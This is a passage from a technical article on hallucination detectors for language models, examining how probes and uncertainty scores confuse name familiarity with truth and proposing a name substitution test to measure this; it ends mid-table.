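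A single feature therefore isn't a good explanation of when Gemma answers and when it abstains. Familiarity may still matter through a broader pattern of activations. Che and Li also tested a direction, the average difference between known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the unknown entities' values along this direction reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but removing those values had little effect.

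The distinction matters less for a detector, because a probe needs only a signal that correlates with the label. The features track familiarity whether or not the model uses them, so the shortcut is available even if Ferrando and colleagues were wrong about the mechanism.

Researchers have also looked for a feature that marks confabulation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down the direction behind a small model's refusals. It found several features for apologetic, polite and hedging language, but none that marked confabulation. This is only weak evidence that no such feature exists, because a single feature dictionary can easily miss one.

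### Statements about things that don't exist

If probes for truth partly measure familiarity, they should have trouble classifying statements about unfamiliar things. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, using probes on sixteen models and statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words.

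Besides true and false statements, they used two kinds with no real truth value. Some contained invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." Others came from well-known fiction, as in "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", from a children's cartoon. Models have probably read a lot about Bikini Bottom and nothing about Norminsk.

The researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one of the other groups as true, retrained the probe on the same activations, and counted how many of its predictions changed.

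| Topic | Invented names relabelled as true | Familiar fiction relabelled as true |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Uses of medicines | 12.2% | 1.3% |
| Word definitions | 40.6% | 8.2% |

(For fiction about word definitions, the paper's counts give 9.0%, so the 8.2% looks like a slip.)

Compared with fictional statements, statements with invented names moved the boundary much more and had activations far closer to those of ordinary true statements. Dies and colleagues conclude that the stability of a model's representation of truth depends more on familiarity than on wording.

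Group sizes may explain some of the difference, since every topic had more statements with invented names than fictional ones. For word definitions, the 3,500 invented statements outnumbered the 2,469 true ones, so relabelling them more than doubled the "true" class. Even with groups of equal size, the experiment would show only that probes are sensitive to how researchers label unfamiliar statements, not that an ordinary probe mistakes unfamiliar truths for falsehoods.

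That sensitivity matters for the web-checked labels in the previous section, which group unverifiable claims with false ones. The results from Dies and colleagues suggest that a choice like this can change how a probe scores other statements, including true ones. The comparison is imperfect because an unverifiable claim in a model's answer may be true, while the Norminsk sentence doesn't correspond to any fact.

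In a smaller study, *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) looked at what Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, retrieves for real and invented names by running pairs of similar prompts through it. In one pair, the first prompt asked what Nikola Tesla invented and the second asked the same about the fictional Ludvig von Vogelkirche. Tuomi subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's, which cancels much of what they share, and converted the remainder into the words it matched most closely.

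The words on Tesla's side included "alternating" and "electric", while Vogelkirche's side had only pieces of the name, such as "Vog" and "von". Similarly, Marie Curie produced "radio" and "radioactive", while an invented scientist produced fragments. The result held when Tuomi used an invented name with the same number of tokens as the real one.

A signal of familiarity can catch some inventions that a measure of uncertainty would miss. Phi-2's entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was nearly the same when it gave a height for New Zealand's Mount Cook (2.14) as for an invented Mount Silverhorn (2.36). But the comparison showed "volcano" and "climbers" for Mount Cook and only typical heights for Silverhorn.

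Tuomi found no "hallucination flag". The method compares real names with invented ones, not true claims with false ones. A false statement about Tesla might well produce the same electrical vocabulary as a true one. The study also uses just a few hand-picked pairs, and Tuomi warns that information can be present in the activations without appearing among the top words.

### False alarms on true names

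Associated hallucinations are errors that look like knowledge. Entity-level detectors also make the opposite mistake of flagging many correct names. Yeh and colleagues found this with all five uncertainty scores they computed from Llama-3-8B and tested on HalluEntity.

They chose the threshold with the best F1 for each method. The false-alarm rates below follow from their reported recall and precision and the 15% of entities that are false. These rates are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

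| Method | What it measures | False entities caught | True entities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How improbable each token is | 74% | about 60% |
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability | 86% | about 75% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Whether likely alternatives would change the meaning | 100% | about 100% |
| SAR | Improbability, weighted by importance to the sentence | 51% | about 25% |
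| Focus | Improbability and entropy of keywords, with uncertainty carried over from earlier words | 66% | about 20% |

At its best threshold, claim-conditioned probability flagged everything. Focus did best overall, but it scores only keywords, so all its false alarms are keywords. Its false-alarm rate for true names is therefore probably well above 20%. In one biography, it highlighted "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale", both correct.

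Correct names are often hard to predict, which may be part of the explanation. An actor's biography could mention any of a dozen films next, so each title has a low probability even if all of them would be true. Rare names are even harder to predict because a model has had fewer chances to learn when they are likely to appear. To compensate, Focus raises the probability of words that occur in few documents.

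SAR raises fewer false alarms on names but misses more of the incorrect ones. It weights each word by how much the sentence's meaning changes when that word is removed. Removing "Santa" from "Santa Cruz" changes the meaning very little, so SAR gives the word little weight even when the place is wrong.

All five methods did worst on biographies with few errors, where the best F1 was only around 0.2. Most names in such a text are correct, so a detector that reacts to names in general would mostly flag correct ones. Yeh and colleagues suggest adding information from a model's internal states, which could reduce these false alarms if the states distinguish recall of the specific fact from recall of the name alone.

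## When a name predicts the wrong answer

Correct names can set off false alarms because they are hard to predict. But when a name, place or date strongly suggests a wrong answer, that answer is easier to predict than the correct one, and a detector that relies on plausibility will rate it higher.

Sigmund Freud, for example, spent most of his life in Vienna but was born in Freiberg, a small town in Moravia. Someone who knew only where he worked would guess that he was born in Vienna. A date can mislead in the same way. Many people would say that Winston Churchill was Britain's prime minister in April 1940 because they associate him with that year, but Neville Chamberlain held the office until May.

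Personal names are an especially common clue because almost every question about a person contains one. Some names indicate a person's origin more clearly than others. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) gives the example of "-ovich", an ending typical of Slavic languages, while "Lee" is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries. Wrong answers guessed from a name overlap with associated hallucinations, but a model can produce them without having learned anything about the person.

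### Guessing from the form of a name

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) gives an early demonstration. The paper tested BERT on the native languages of French-speaking actors. BERT correctly predicted "French" for Jean Marais, but it predicted "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi and "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez. Given these errors, and since Jean is a typical French name, the correct answer isn't good evidence that BERT had learned anything about Marais.

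The researchers then removed questions with helpful names from LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, and BERT's score fell from 29% to 20%. Most of the fall came from removing questions that contain their own answer, such as who makes the Apple Watch. Removing questions with revealing personal names accounted for only about 2 points, although that filter covered only a few types of question. A version of BERT that received a learned vector for each entity instead of the spelled-out name fell by less than 1 point overall.

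A name can also produce a stable answer when the person doesn't exist. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, gave models unfinished sentences about invented people. They counted a completion as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the sentence. From Llama 2 7B they collected 8,414 confident completions traceable to a single surface cue, such as the form of the name or the wording of the prompt. They also found that GPT-2 XL had probably relied on such cues for 510 of 1,209 facts that it completes correctly and that researchers often use to study recall.

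### An experiment with invented people

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how these clues affect hallucination detectors. They generated 20,000 fictional people, each with a randomly drawn first, middle and last name, plus a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city.

The researchers then linked surnames to attributes, much as real surnames ending in "-kov" are linked to Russian birthplaces. The strength of the link is ρ (rho), the probability that a person gets the attribute assigned to their surname. Otherwise, a program picks the attribute at random from all possible values. The surname gives no information about the attribute at ρ = 0 and determines it at ρ = 1.

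Small GPT-2-style models started from scratch and trained on 50 differently worded texts about each of the first 10,000 people, then on 30 questions and answers about each of the first 5,000. In a second version of the experiment, SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model, trained on the same profiles mixed with ordinary web text.

To test detectors on the models trained from scratch, the researchers took 2,000 people from the training data and made a copy of each with a different middle name. They asked the model where each person was born, then counted answers about the original people as factual and answers about the copies as hallucinated. For SmolLM2, they used 2,000 random people absent from the training data instead of the copies.

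The five detectors were a linear probe, perplexity (a measure of token improbability), entropy, a version of entropy computed within a short stretch of text, and a score that summarises the model's attention patterns.

Some detectors separated the two groups well at ρ = 0, but their AUCs fell sharply as ρ rose, and by ρ = 0.9 most performed poorly. The same pattern held for the models trained from scratch and for SmolLM2, and it also appeared in accuracy and in recall at a 5% false positive rate. As ρ rose, the models more often gave the answer the surname suggested for people absent from the training data.

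The clue can also be the wording of a question. In a further experiment, the researchers linked this wording to the attribute the question asked about. Perplexity had an AUC of almost 1.0 without this link and did far worse when the link was strong.

### A person the model has never seen

One of the fictional people in the paper is Gracie Tessa Howell, who was born in Camden, New Jersey. Suppose the surname Howell is associated with Camden, there are 200 possible birth cities, and ρ is 0.9. What should a model output when asked where Gracie Maria Howell, who is not in its training data, was born?

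About 90% of the Howells in the training data were born in Camden, so a model that learned this pattern perfectly would give Camden a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/200, or about 0.90. It would give each of the other 199 cities 0.0005. The table shows how this model's guess changes with ρ.

| ρ | Probability of the top answer | Entropy | Share of guesses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 7.6 bits | 99.5% |
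| 0.5 | 50% | 4.8 bits | 50% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 1.2 bits | 10% |

For a person the model has memorised, the entropy is close to 0, so the gap between known and unknown people shrinks from 7.6 bits to 1.2 bits. The smaller gap would still be enough for a perfect detector, but real models memorise some people better than others, and that variation probably hides much of the gap.

The model is confident that a Howell was born in Camden because nine in ten were. If Gracie Maria was born in Boston, the false answer "Camden" has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and the true answer "Boston" has a surprisal of 11 bits. A detector that relies on plausibility would therefore accept "Camden" and flag "Boston" as a hallucination.

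Nothing in her name distinguishes her from an unseen Howell who was born in Camden. Among such people, a detector without outside evidence can do no better than an AUC of 0.5, however it reads the model's activations. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues more broadly that the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones is often missing even from a model's internal states. But a model could in principle do better on exceptions it has read about, because it may have stored the true birthplace.

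The example also reveals a problem with the experiment's labels. The experiment counts an answer as "hallucinated" if the person is absent from the training data, and a copy with a new middle name has no true birthplace. This hardly matters at ρ = 0, because almost every guess about a new person would be wrong. But if the new people were drawn by the same rules as the old ones, 90% of the guesses at ρ = 0.9 would be right, and the test would still count them all as hallucinations. The falling AUCs show that detectors get worse at recognising when a model is guessing, which isn't quite the same as getting worse at recognising false answers.

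### Refusal training and model size

Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" about people they had not seen. They then measured accuracy on 5,000 known people and the refusal rate on 5,000 unknown people, whose names followed the same distribution.

Both measures got worse as ρ rose. Larger models did no better, across sizes from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters. This range is narrow by current standards, so the result doesn't rule out that size could help.

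The paper describes the loss of accuracy as suppressed knowledge retrieval. The models almost never gave a false answer about a known person, so nearly all of the lost accuracy came from refusing questions they should have answered. With a strong surname link, the models refused more questions about people they knew and answered more about people they didn't, which suggests that the training had not produced a clear boundary between the two groups.

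Training a model to refuse questions about some attributes also didn't carry over to others. For instance, a model that had learned to decline questions about unknown people's birth cities would not reliably decline questions about their employers.

### Questions to real models

Confident errors may matter more as models improve. Kim and colleagues argue that as models learn to express uncertainty, most of their remaining errors will be confident ones, which give uncertainty-based detectors the least signal.

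Wang and colleagues looked for the surname effect outside a controlled setting, using SimpleQA questions and four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They could not set ρ for real training data, so they estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia.

They first ran each question ten times and took the most common answer. A language model then extracted the entities from the question and the answer, and the researchers compared the sets of articles that mention them. If *A* is the set for the question and *B* is the set for the answer, the overlap is

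J = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

This measure is called the Jaccard similarity (J). If 1,000 articles mention the first entity, 400 mention the second and 100 mention both, then J = 100/1,300, or about 0.08. The researchers sorted the questions into five groups, from highest overlap to lowest.

One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

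| Entity in the question | Overlap with the ACM (wrong) | Overlap with the American Academy (right) |
|---|---|---|
| "computer scientist" | 0.0785 | 0.0099 |
| "Sarita Vikram Adve" | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the error to the link between the ACM and computer scientists in general. The table is consistent with this, but there is also more overlap between Adve herself and the ACM, so the model may have relied on something it learned about her.

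Across all questions, models were more confident where the overlap was higher. They rated their confidence higher on a 1-to-5 scale, and their ten answers agreed more often. The researchers could collect only these two signals from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, which they used through an online service that doesn't expose internal states.

The same five kinds of detector as before were tested on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Every detector's AUC declined steadily as the overlap rose, and in the highest-overlap group most were barely better than guessing.

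This matches the laboratory result but is weaker evidence that associations cause the problem, because the groups here contain different questions, which may differ in other ways, whereas only ρ changed in the laboratory. For example, a question about a learned society has only a few famous candidates, while a question about a date has thousands. Ten answers will agree more often when there are fewer plausible options, even if the association is no stronger.

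The overlap measure compares the question with whatever answer the model gave, so it is also high for correct answers that Wikipedia mentions often. If the average confidence scores include correct answers, part of the rise could come from questions whose answers the models knew.

Overlap also depends on how common each entity is, because J can't exceed the smaller number of articles divided by the larger. If 3 articles mention a scientist and 5,000 mention a society, J can't be above 0.0006, even if all three articles also mention the society. The highest group therefore tends to contain pairs of similarly common entities. A fairer test would compare high-overlap and low-overlap questions with the same type of answer, similar popularity and similar accuracy.

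### Why a model that generalises becomes confident

Wang and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem about kernel regression, a method that predicts the label of a new point from training points similar to it. In their simplified data, every input is a point on a sphere and has a label of +1 or −1. The sphere has two kinds of region:

- In the **correlation regions**, which cover a share of the sphere close to ρ, 99% of points have the same label as their neighbours. These stand for surnames that nearly always go with one birthplace.
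- In the **noisy region**, each label is a coin flip, so a model can only memorise it.

The model's output *f*(*x*) is a number. Its sign is the predicted label, and its size is the model's confidence. The detector flags any answer for which |*f*(*x*)| is below a threshold τ.

The average label in a correlation region is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, or −0.98 where the usual label is −1. For a new point, the theorem shows that as the training set grows,

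|*f*(*x*)| → 0.98 in the correlation regions, and |*f*(*x*)| → 0 in the noisy region.

A detector with any fixed threshold below 0.98 will therefore catch guesses in the noisy region but miss them in the correlation regions.

The result assumes that the model fits every training label exactly and still generalises well, a combination known as benign overfitting. It also assumes a smooth kernel (the function that measures similarity), a smooth pattern to learn, and distinct training points. Either the number of dimensions must grow with the training set, or the kernel must include a narrow spike that lets it memorise individual points.

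Other versions of the method also fail. Adding a penalty for complexity makes the model ignore the coin flips, so it no longer recognises its own training points in the noisy region. Making the kernel extremely narrow lets the model memorise every training point and return zero everywhere else. This makes detection trivial, but the model learns nothing it can apply to new cases.

The theorem explains why learning a useful pattern makes a model confident about new cases, but it doesn't prove that detection is impossible. The model's output is exactly 1 or −1 on its training points and close to 0.98 in absolute value on typical new points in the correlation regions. A threshold of 0.99 could separate the two in principle, and AUC is calculated across all thresholds. In practice the gap may be too small to use. When the researchers trained small neural networks on similar data, AUC fell as ρ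 rose.

As in the laboratory experiment, a "hallucination" here is any answer about a new point, including the 99% of answers in the correlation regions that are correct. The theorem covers only confidence, so it doesn't limit what a probe could detect in a model's activations. Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to extremely wide neural networks, which behave much like kernel regression, but that approximation leaves out much of how real language models learn.

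### Later experiments and detectors

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They created 50 matched pairs of fictional people who shared several facts, then varied how often they trained a model on one of the shared facts attached to one person. More exposure shifted later answers towards that person in all three models tested. The shift, measured as a difference in average log-probability, ranged from 0.06 in Llama-3.2 to 0.56 in Ministral-3. This confirms that training frequency can cause such preferences, but the experiment didn't test whether they make errors harder to detect.

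Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) studied confident errors in *The Detectability Gap*. They asked four models the same questions three times and separated wrong answers that repeated from wrong answers that varied. Asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered "baseball" three times, but he is a footballer. The paper doesn't trace such errors to a particular clue, although Noto's Japanese name and the popularity of baseball in Japan would make "baseball" a natural guess.

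Disagreement between the three answers detected varying errors with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.96 and repeated errors with AUCs of 0.34 to 0.55. The researchers warn that this result is partly circular, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. The gap was smaller with two other measures of variation, but it appeared in every test.

Repeated errors could be detected to some extent. Two of the models were diffusion language models, which write by filling in blanks over many steps. A classifier that tracked the model's confidence during those steps had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors. Repeated errors made up 16% to 77% of all errors, depending on the model and dataset, so a detector that works on one model's errors may miss most of another's.

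In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) designed a detector for errors that a model repeats with confidence. It adds a little random noise to the model's representation of the question, then measures how much this changes the gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the model to make its answer more likely. They expect the gradient to change less for well-supported facts than for errors memorised from a few examples.

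On questions that models answered consistently, the detector had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78. It beat all six alternatives in every test, though sometimes by less than 0.01. It may be less suited to errors caused by names. A model learns a surname pattern from many people, so the pattern should be stable, and the model's memory of an exception is more likely to be fragile. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may flag rare true facts, but argue that this caution is desirable in high-stakes uses. On accurate text about obscure people, the detector would produce the same false alarms as a familiarity detector.

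The detector from Tong and colleagues targets misleading associations more directly. In one of their questions, the model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton, perhaps because it links him more strongly with the label than Stewart.

The method works in two stages:

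1. It blanks out each key phrase in turn and measures how far the model's preference between the two candidates moves.
2. It removes an influential phrase and repeats the test on the phrases that remain.

If a misleading phrase caused the error, the model should answer correctly once the phrase is removed, but if the original answer was right, removing its main support should leave the model with low confidence in any answer. The second stage is necessary because correct answers depend on single phrases about as strongly as wrong ones do.

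A classifier then uses these changes to predict whether the original answer was correct. The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B on ScientistQA, a set of two-choice questions about scientists, and on similar questions the classifier had not trained on, about athletes, musicians and buildings.

| Method | Scientists, model knows the facts | All scientist questions | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing key phrases | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
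| Best detector using internal representations | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.59 | 0.58 | – |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.53 | – |
| Checking both candidates against full profiles | 0.93 | 0.99 | – |

These results show that some confident errors leave a strong signal when a model has learned the relevant facts. When it hasn't, the signal is weaker, and checking the candidates against written profiles works much better. The method also needs a rival answer to compare and a clue it can remove separately. In a question about where Gracie Howell was born, the misleading clue is part of her name, so removing it also removes part of what identifies her.

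## The name substitution test

The name substitution test replaces a person's whole name in a claim with another, because a tester can't remove a misleading clue that is part of the name. It varies the claim's truth and the name's familiarity separately, and measures how much each change affects a detector's score.

### Crossing truth with familiarity

The simplest version needs four names for one sentence, such as "One of the founders of Apple was ...".

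| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Famous name | Steve Jobs | Bill Gates |
| Obscure name | Ronald Wayne | Gary Kildall |

Jobs, Wayne and Steve Wozniak founded Apple in 1976, while Gates and Kildall founded software companies. Jobs, Wayne, Gates and Kildall are all American men from the early computer industry, so a detector can't use nationality, period or profession to tell which of them founded Apple. A detector that tracked familiarity instead of truth would wrongly pass Gates as a founder of Apple and flag Wayne.

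Few subjects have both a famous and an obscure correct answer, so for the rest a tester can swap the names in two true sentences. "The director of *Jaws* was Steven Spielberg" and "The director of *Taxi Driver* was Martin Scorsese" both become false after the swap. Each name then appears once in a true sentence and once in a false one, so the true and false names match exactly in type, length and frequency. A detector that uses only the name, and gives Scorsese a higher hallucination score than Spielberg, will rank the two *Jaws* sentences correctly and the two *Taxi Driver* sentences incorrectly. It will therefore get exactly half of such pairs right.

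The same exchange works for obscure films, such as *Carnival of Souls* (Herk Harvey) and *The Beast of Yucca Flats* (Coleman Francis). But in these sentences both the film and the director are obscure, so the familiarity effect comes from the whole sentence rather than the name alone. Subjects like Apple are worth the extra effort because only the name changes.

To run the test:

1. Choose relations with complete lists of correct answers, such as founders, directors or places of birth. Write one short sentence for each, with the name at the end.
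2. Measure how familiar the names are, and keep only those that are clearly famous or clearly obscure.
3. For each true sentence, find a false name of the same type with similar familiarity and the same number of tokens. It should also fit the sentence about as well.
4. Check by hand that the false claims are false and that both versions read naturally.
5. Ask the language model about each fact, and record whether it knows the answer.
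6. Run the finished detector on every sentence without retraining it, and score each name as the detector normally would.
7. Compare the scores within each pair and across the four cells.

### Matching the names

Familiarity has no single measure. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared two common measures for 35,868 entities, Wikipedia page views and how often the name appears in 200,000 Wikipedia articles, and found a correlation of only 0.34. A tester who matched names on page views alone could easily leave a large difference in how often they appeared in the model's training data. Using both measures and keeping the names on which they agree is safer. Asking the model about each entity's attributes, as Ferrando and colleagues did, is a more direct check.

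Names also need matching token counts, because many detectors take the highest score in the span. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) compared famous Polish athletes with invented ones. Although the invented names were roughly matched for length, token count alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.61 or 0.68, depending on the model's tokenizer. For writers and musicians, the matching was tighter and token count did no better than chance.

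A separate check, using real names that sound invented, shows whether a detector is reacting to spelling. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) includes questions about real places of this kind, such as Vanuatu, alongside obviously invented ones such as "Karvistan". Invented names can't fill the obscure row, because a claim that an invented person founded Apple can't be true. Comparing famous names with invented ones would therefore change both truth and familiarity at once.

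Brzezinka's results show why this separation is necessary. Simple measures of activation concentration separated famous names from real but obscure ones with AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00, so a detector can use a very strong familiarity signal. Separating correct from incorrect answers about famous athletes was much harder. The best probe reached 0.93, but results were inconsistent across models and grading rules, and one probe did no better than would be expected by chance when searching for the best layer. The comparison covers only 42 famous athletes, so it can't establish how well a probe can track truth.

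### A worked example

Suppose that a detector gives the average scores below. The numbers are invented.

| | True | False | Effect of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous name | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Obscure name | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Effect of familiarity | 0.50 | 0.50 | |

Replacing a famous name with an obscure one raises the average score by 0.50, whether the claim is true or false. Making the claim false raises it by 0.05 for either kind of name. If individual scores stayed close to these averages, a threshold of 0.5 would flag every claim with an obscure name and none with a famous one.

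An ordinary benchmark would hide this. In the earlier familiarity example, 80% of the false entities and 10% of the true ones were unfamiliar. The average score would therefore be 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.55 for false entities and 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.15 for true ones. Of the 0.40 gap between them, 0.35 would come from familiarity and only 0.05 from truth.

### Three substitutions

The name substitution test checks whether a detector responds to truth by replacing a correct name with an equally familiar wrong one, such as Jobs with Gates. The hallucination score should rise. If it doesn't, either the detector isn't using the truth of the claim or the model doesn't know the fact.

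Replacing a true name with another true one tests for false alarms. The new name can be a different correct answer, such as Wayne instead of Jobs, or an alias. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used aliases from the Wikidata database, for example changing "Saint Peter" to "Simon Peter". A detector that tracks truth should give both versions about the same score. Replacing a famous correct name with an obscure one tests whether the score depends on familiarity, while using an equally familiar name shows how much the score changes with wording alone.

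The remaining substitution, for detectors that check a text against a source, puts the same new name in both. If an article reports that Leo Varadkar met Justin Trudeau and a summary repeats this, replacing Varadkar with an obscure name in both texts leaves the summary as well supported as before. The claim may now be false, but the detector is only supposed to compare the texts, so its score should not change.

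The table shows what three simple kinds of detector would do. The surprise detector scores a name by how improbable it is under the language model.

| Substitution | Truth or support | Familiarity | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| True name to an equally familiar false one | Rises | Holds | Usually rises |
| Famous true name to an obscure true one | Holds | Rises | Usually rises |
| Famous name to an obscure one in both source and answer | Holds | Rises | Changes little |

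A surprise detector's score should change little in the last case because the new name already appears in the source, which makes it easier for the model to predict in the answer.

A tester who substitutes a name in a source has to change every mention, because a few leftover mentions could turn a test of support into a test of conflicting evidence. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) changed the answer in different shares of the passages given to a question-answering model. With a quarter of the passages changed, the model gave the original answer 67% of the time and the new one 10%. With all of them changed, it gave the original answer 0% of the time and the new one 68%.

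A fixed list pairing each old name with one new name helps keep the replacements consistent. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) uses such a list to put fictional names into text about real entities, and to restore real names to text that a model wrote about fictional ones. This separates the effect of the names from that of other differences in the writing. For testers who need real names as replacements, *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) collected a bank of 76,953 entities, sorted by type, from the passages of an existing reading test.

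### Measuring the effect

The basic measure is the paired score difference,

*d* = score with the false name − score with the true name

averaged over all pairs. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs.

The share of pairs ranked correctly is the fraction in which the false name gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. With 400 pairs, the standard error at that level is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 52% would be indistinguishable from guessing, while 60% would be four standard errors above it. With 100 pairs in a group, the standard error doubles to 5 points.

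These measures can give quite different impressions. If the score rose by 0.05 in every pair, the detector would rank all the pairs correctly despite the small average effect. If the differences followed a bell curve with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.2, it would rank only about 60% correctly. The averages alone therefore don't show whether the detector in the worked example has a weak but dependable signal of truth alongside a large familiarity effect.

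Results for each cell show where the signal works. The most revealing comparison is between famous false names and obscure true ones, because a detector that tracks familiarity would rank them the opposite way from one that tracks truth. In the worked example, the obscure true names score 0.45 higher on average, so this detector would usually get these comparisons wrong.

Comparing the size of the truth effect between cells needs care because the squeezing in a probe's last step compresses differences near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.10 to 0.15 requires an increase of about 0.46 in the raw score, but a rise from 0.60 to 0.65 requires only about 0.21. The two effects in the worked example look equal only after squeezing. The share of pairs ranked correctly avoids this problem, because squeezing never changes the order of two scores.

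For substitutions that should not change the score, the tester should decide beforehand how large an average change is acceptable, such as 0.02 in either direction. The tester should also report the average size of the changes, ignoring direction, because rises and falls can cancel out.

### Confounds and their controls

A replacement name may be harder for the model to predict than the original even if it is correct, so a rise in the score may have nothing to do with truth. The tester can estimate this effect by swapping in another correct, equally familiar name, and then subtract it.

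Correcting natural errors gives another estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that replacing a true name with a false one raises the score by 0.12, and that replacing a model's own false name with the true one raises it by 0.04. If editing has the same effect in both directions, the editing effect is (0.12 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.08 and the truth effect is (0.12 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.04. A tester who tried only the first replacement would overstate the truth effect by a factor of three.

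However, matching the names for surprise could remove real evidence of truth. If a model has learned who directed *Jaws*, it gives Scorsese a low probability because the claim is false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) instead adds examples to the prompt that make the false answer more probable than the true one. This should reverse the predictions of a probe that relies on probability, but not those of one that tracks truth.

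**The model may not have learned the fact, even if the person is famous.** Under the strictest grading, the largest model that Brzezinka tested gave fully correct answers about 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest did so for none. If a model has learned fewer of the facts about obscure people, the truth effect will be smaller for obscure names, even if the detector uses what the model has learned equally well for both groups.

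The control is to ask the model about each fact and analyse the known and unknown facts separately. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses a similar control for questions that ask a model to choose between two scientists. It checks whether the model knows the relevant fact about each one. It also found fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a more famous false name doesn't always cause more errors. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), a review of substitution tests, also separates known from unknown facts, because a changed passage contradicts the model's knowledge only if the model knew the original fact.

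The unknown facts provide a check on the test itself. If the model has learned nothing about a fact, a detector without outside evidence should rank about half of those pairs correctly. A much higher score suggests that the detector is picking up cues in the false names themselves, but it isn't proof, because models can sometimes identify a correct answer that they can't generate.

**The new name may make another claim false.** In "Apple's founders included Steve Jobs, who returned to run the company in 1997", replacing Jobs with Wayne keeps the first claim true but makes the second false, so a higher detector score would be correct. Sentences with a single claim avoid this problem. In longer passages, the tester has to check every statement about the person, including those that use a pronoun.

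A false name can also turn out to be correct. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, reduced this risk by using relations in which a subject normally has only one answer. Testing alternative correct answers requires relations with several answers, so the test needs a complete list of them. People should also read a sample of the edited passages. When Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with others of the same type, they judged 84% of the new passages grammatical, compared with 98% of the originals.

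**The signal may come later than the name.** In "Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*", the model processes "Spielberg" before the film's title, so no probe on its activations at the name could detect whether the claim is true. The test sentences therefore end with the name, though even then the evidence may be clearest at the full stop.

Testers can record scores for the name and the next few tokens, but detectors may have learned to ignore the tokens after the name. For example, the loss that Obeso and colleagues used penalised high scores outside annotated entities early in training. A low score after the name therefore doesn't mean that the activations there contain no evidence. Training a separate probe on those tokens would show whether they do. In a longer answer, testers also need to consider the text after the replaced name, because the model wrote it to follow the original name.

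### Experiments on models' answers

Researchers have used name substitution for years to study how language models answer questions. Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage and checked whether a model would use the new one. In one example, they changed a passage about the First World War to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. The model still answered Germany.

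They tested only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage. A model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. It returned to the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a model trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. The rest of the answers matched neither name. Even when the replacement was only an alias, the Natural Questions model gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. (Some of these were other names for the right answer, which the strict scoring didn't accept.)

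The study also measured confidence, which comes closer to detection. On questions from its training data, the model was more confident with the original passage than with the changed one in 74% of cases, compared with 64% for answers that hadn't appeared in training. Many substitutions therefore lower the model's confidence even though the new answer is correct for the changed passage, so a source-checking detector that relied on confidence would raise false alarms.

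In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment closer to the test for source-checking detectors. They gave models a premise and asked whether a second statement followed from it. For example, "India exports tons of rice" implies "India exports rice". They then put the same new names in both statements, such as "Sloterdijk" for "India" and "oatmeal cookies" for "rice", so the correct answer stayed the same.

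The table shows how often each model failed to accept a conclusion that did follow. In a source-checking detector, these failures would be false alarms.

| Model | Original names | Rare names | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|
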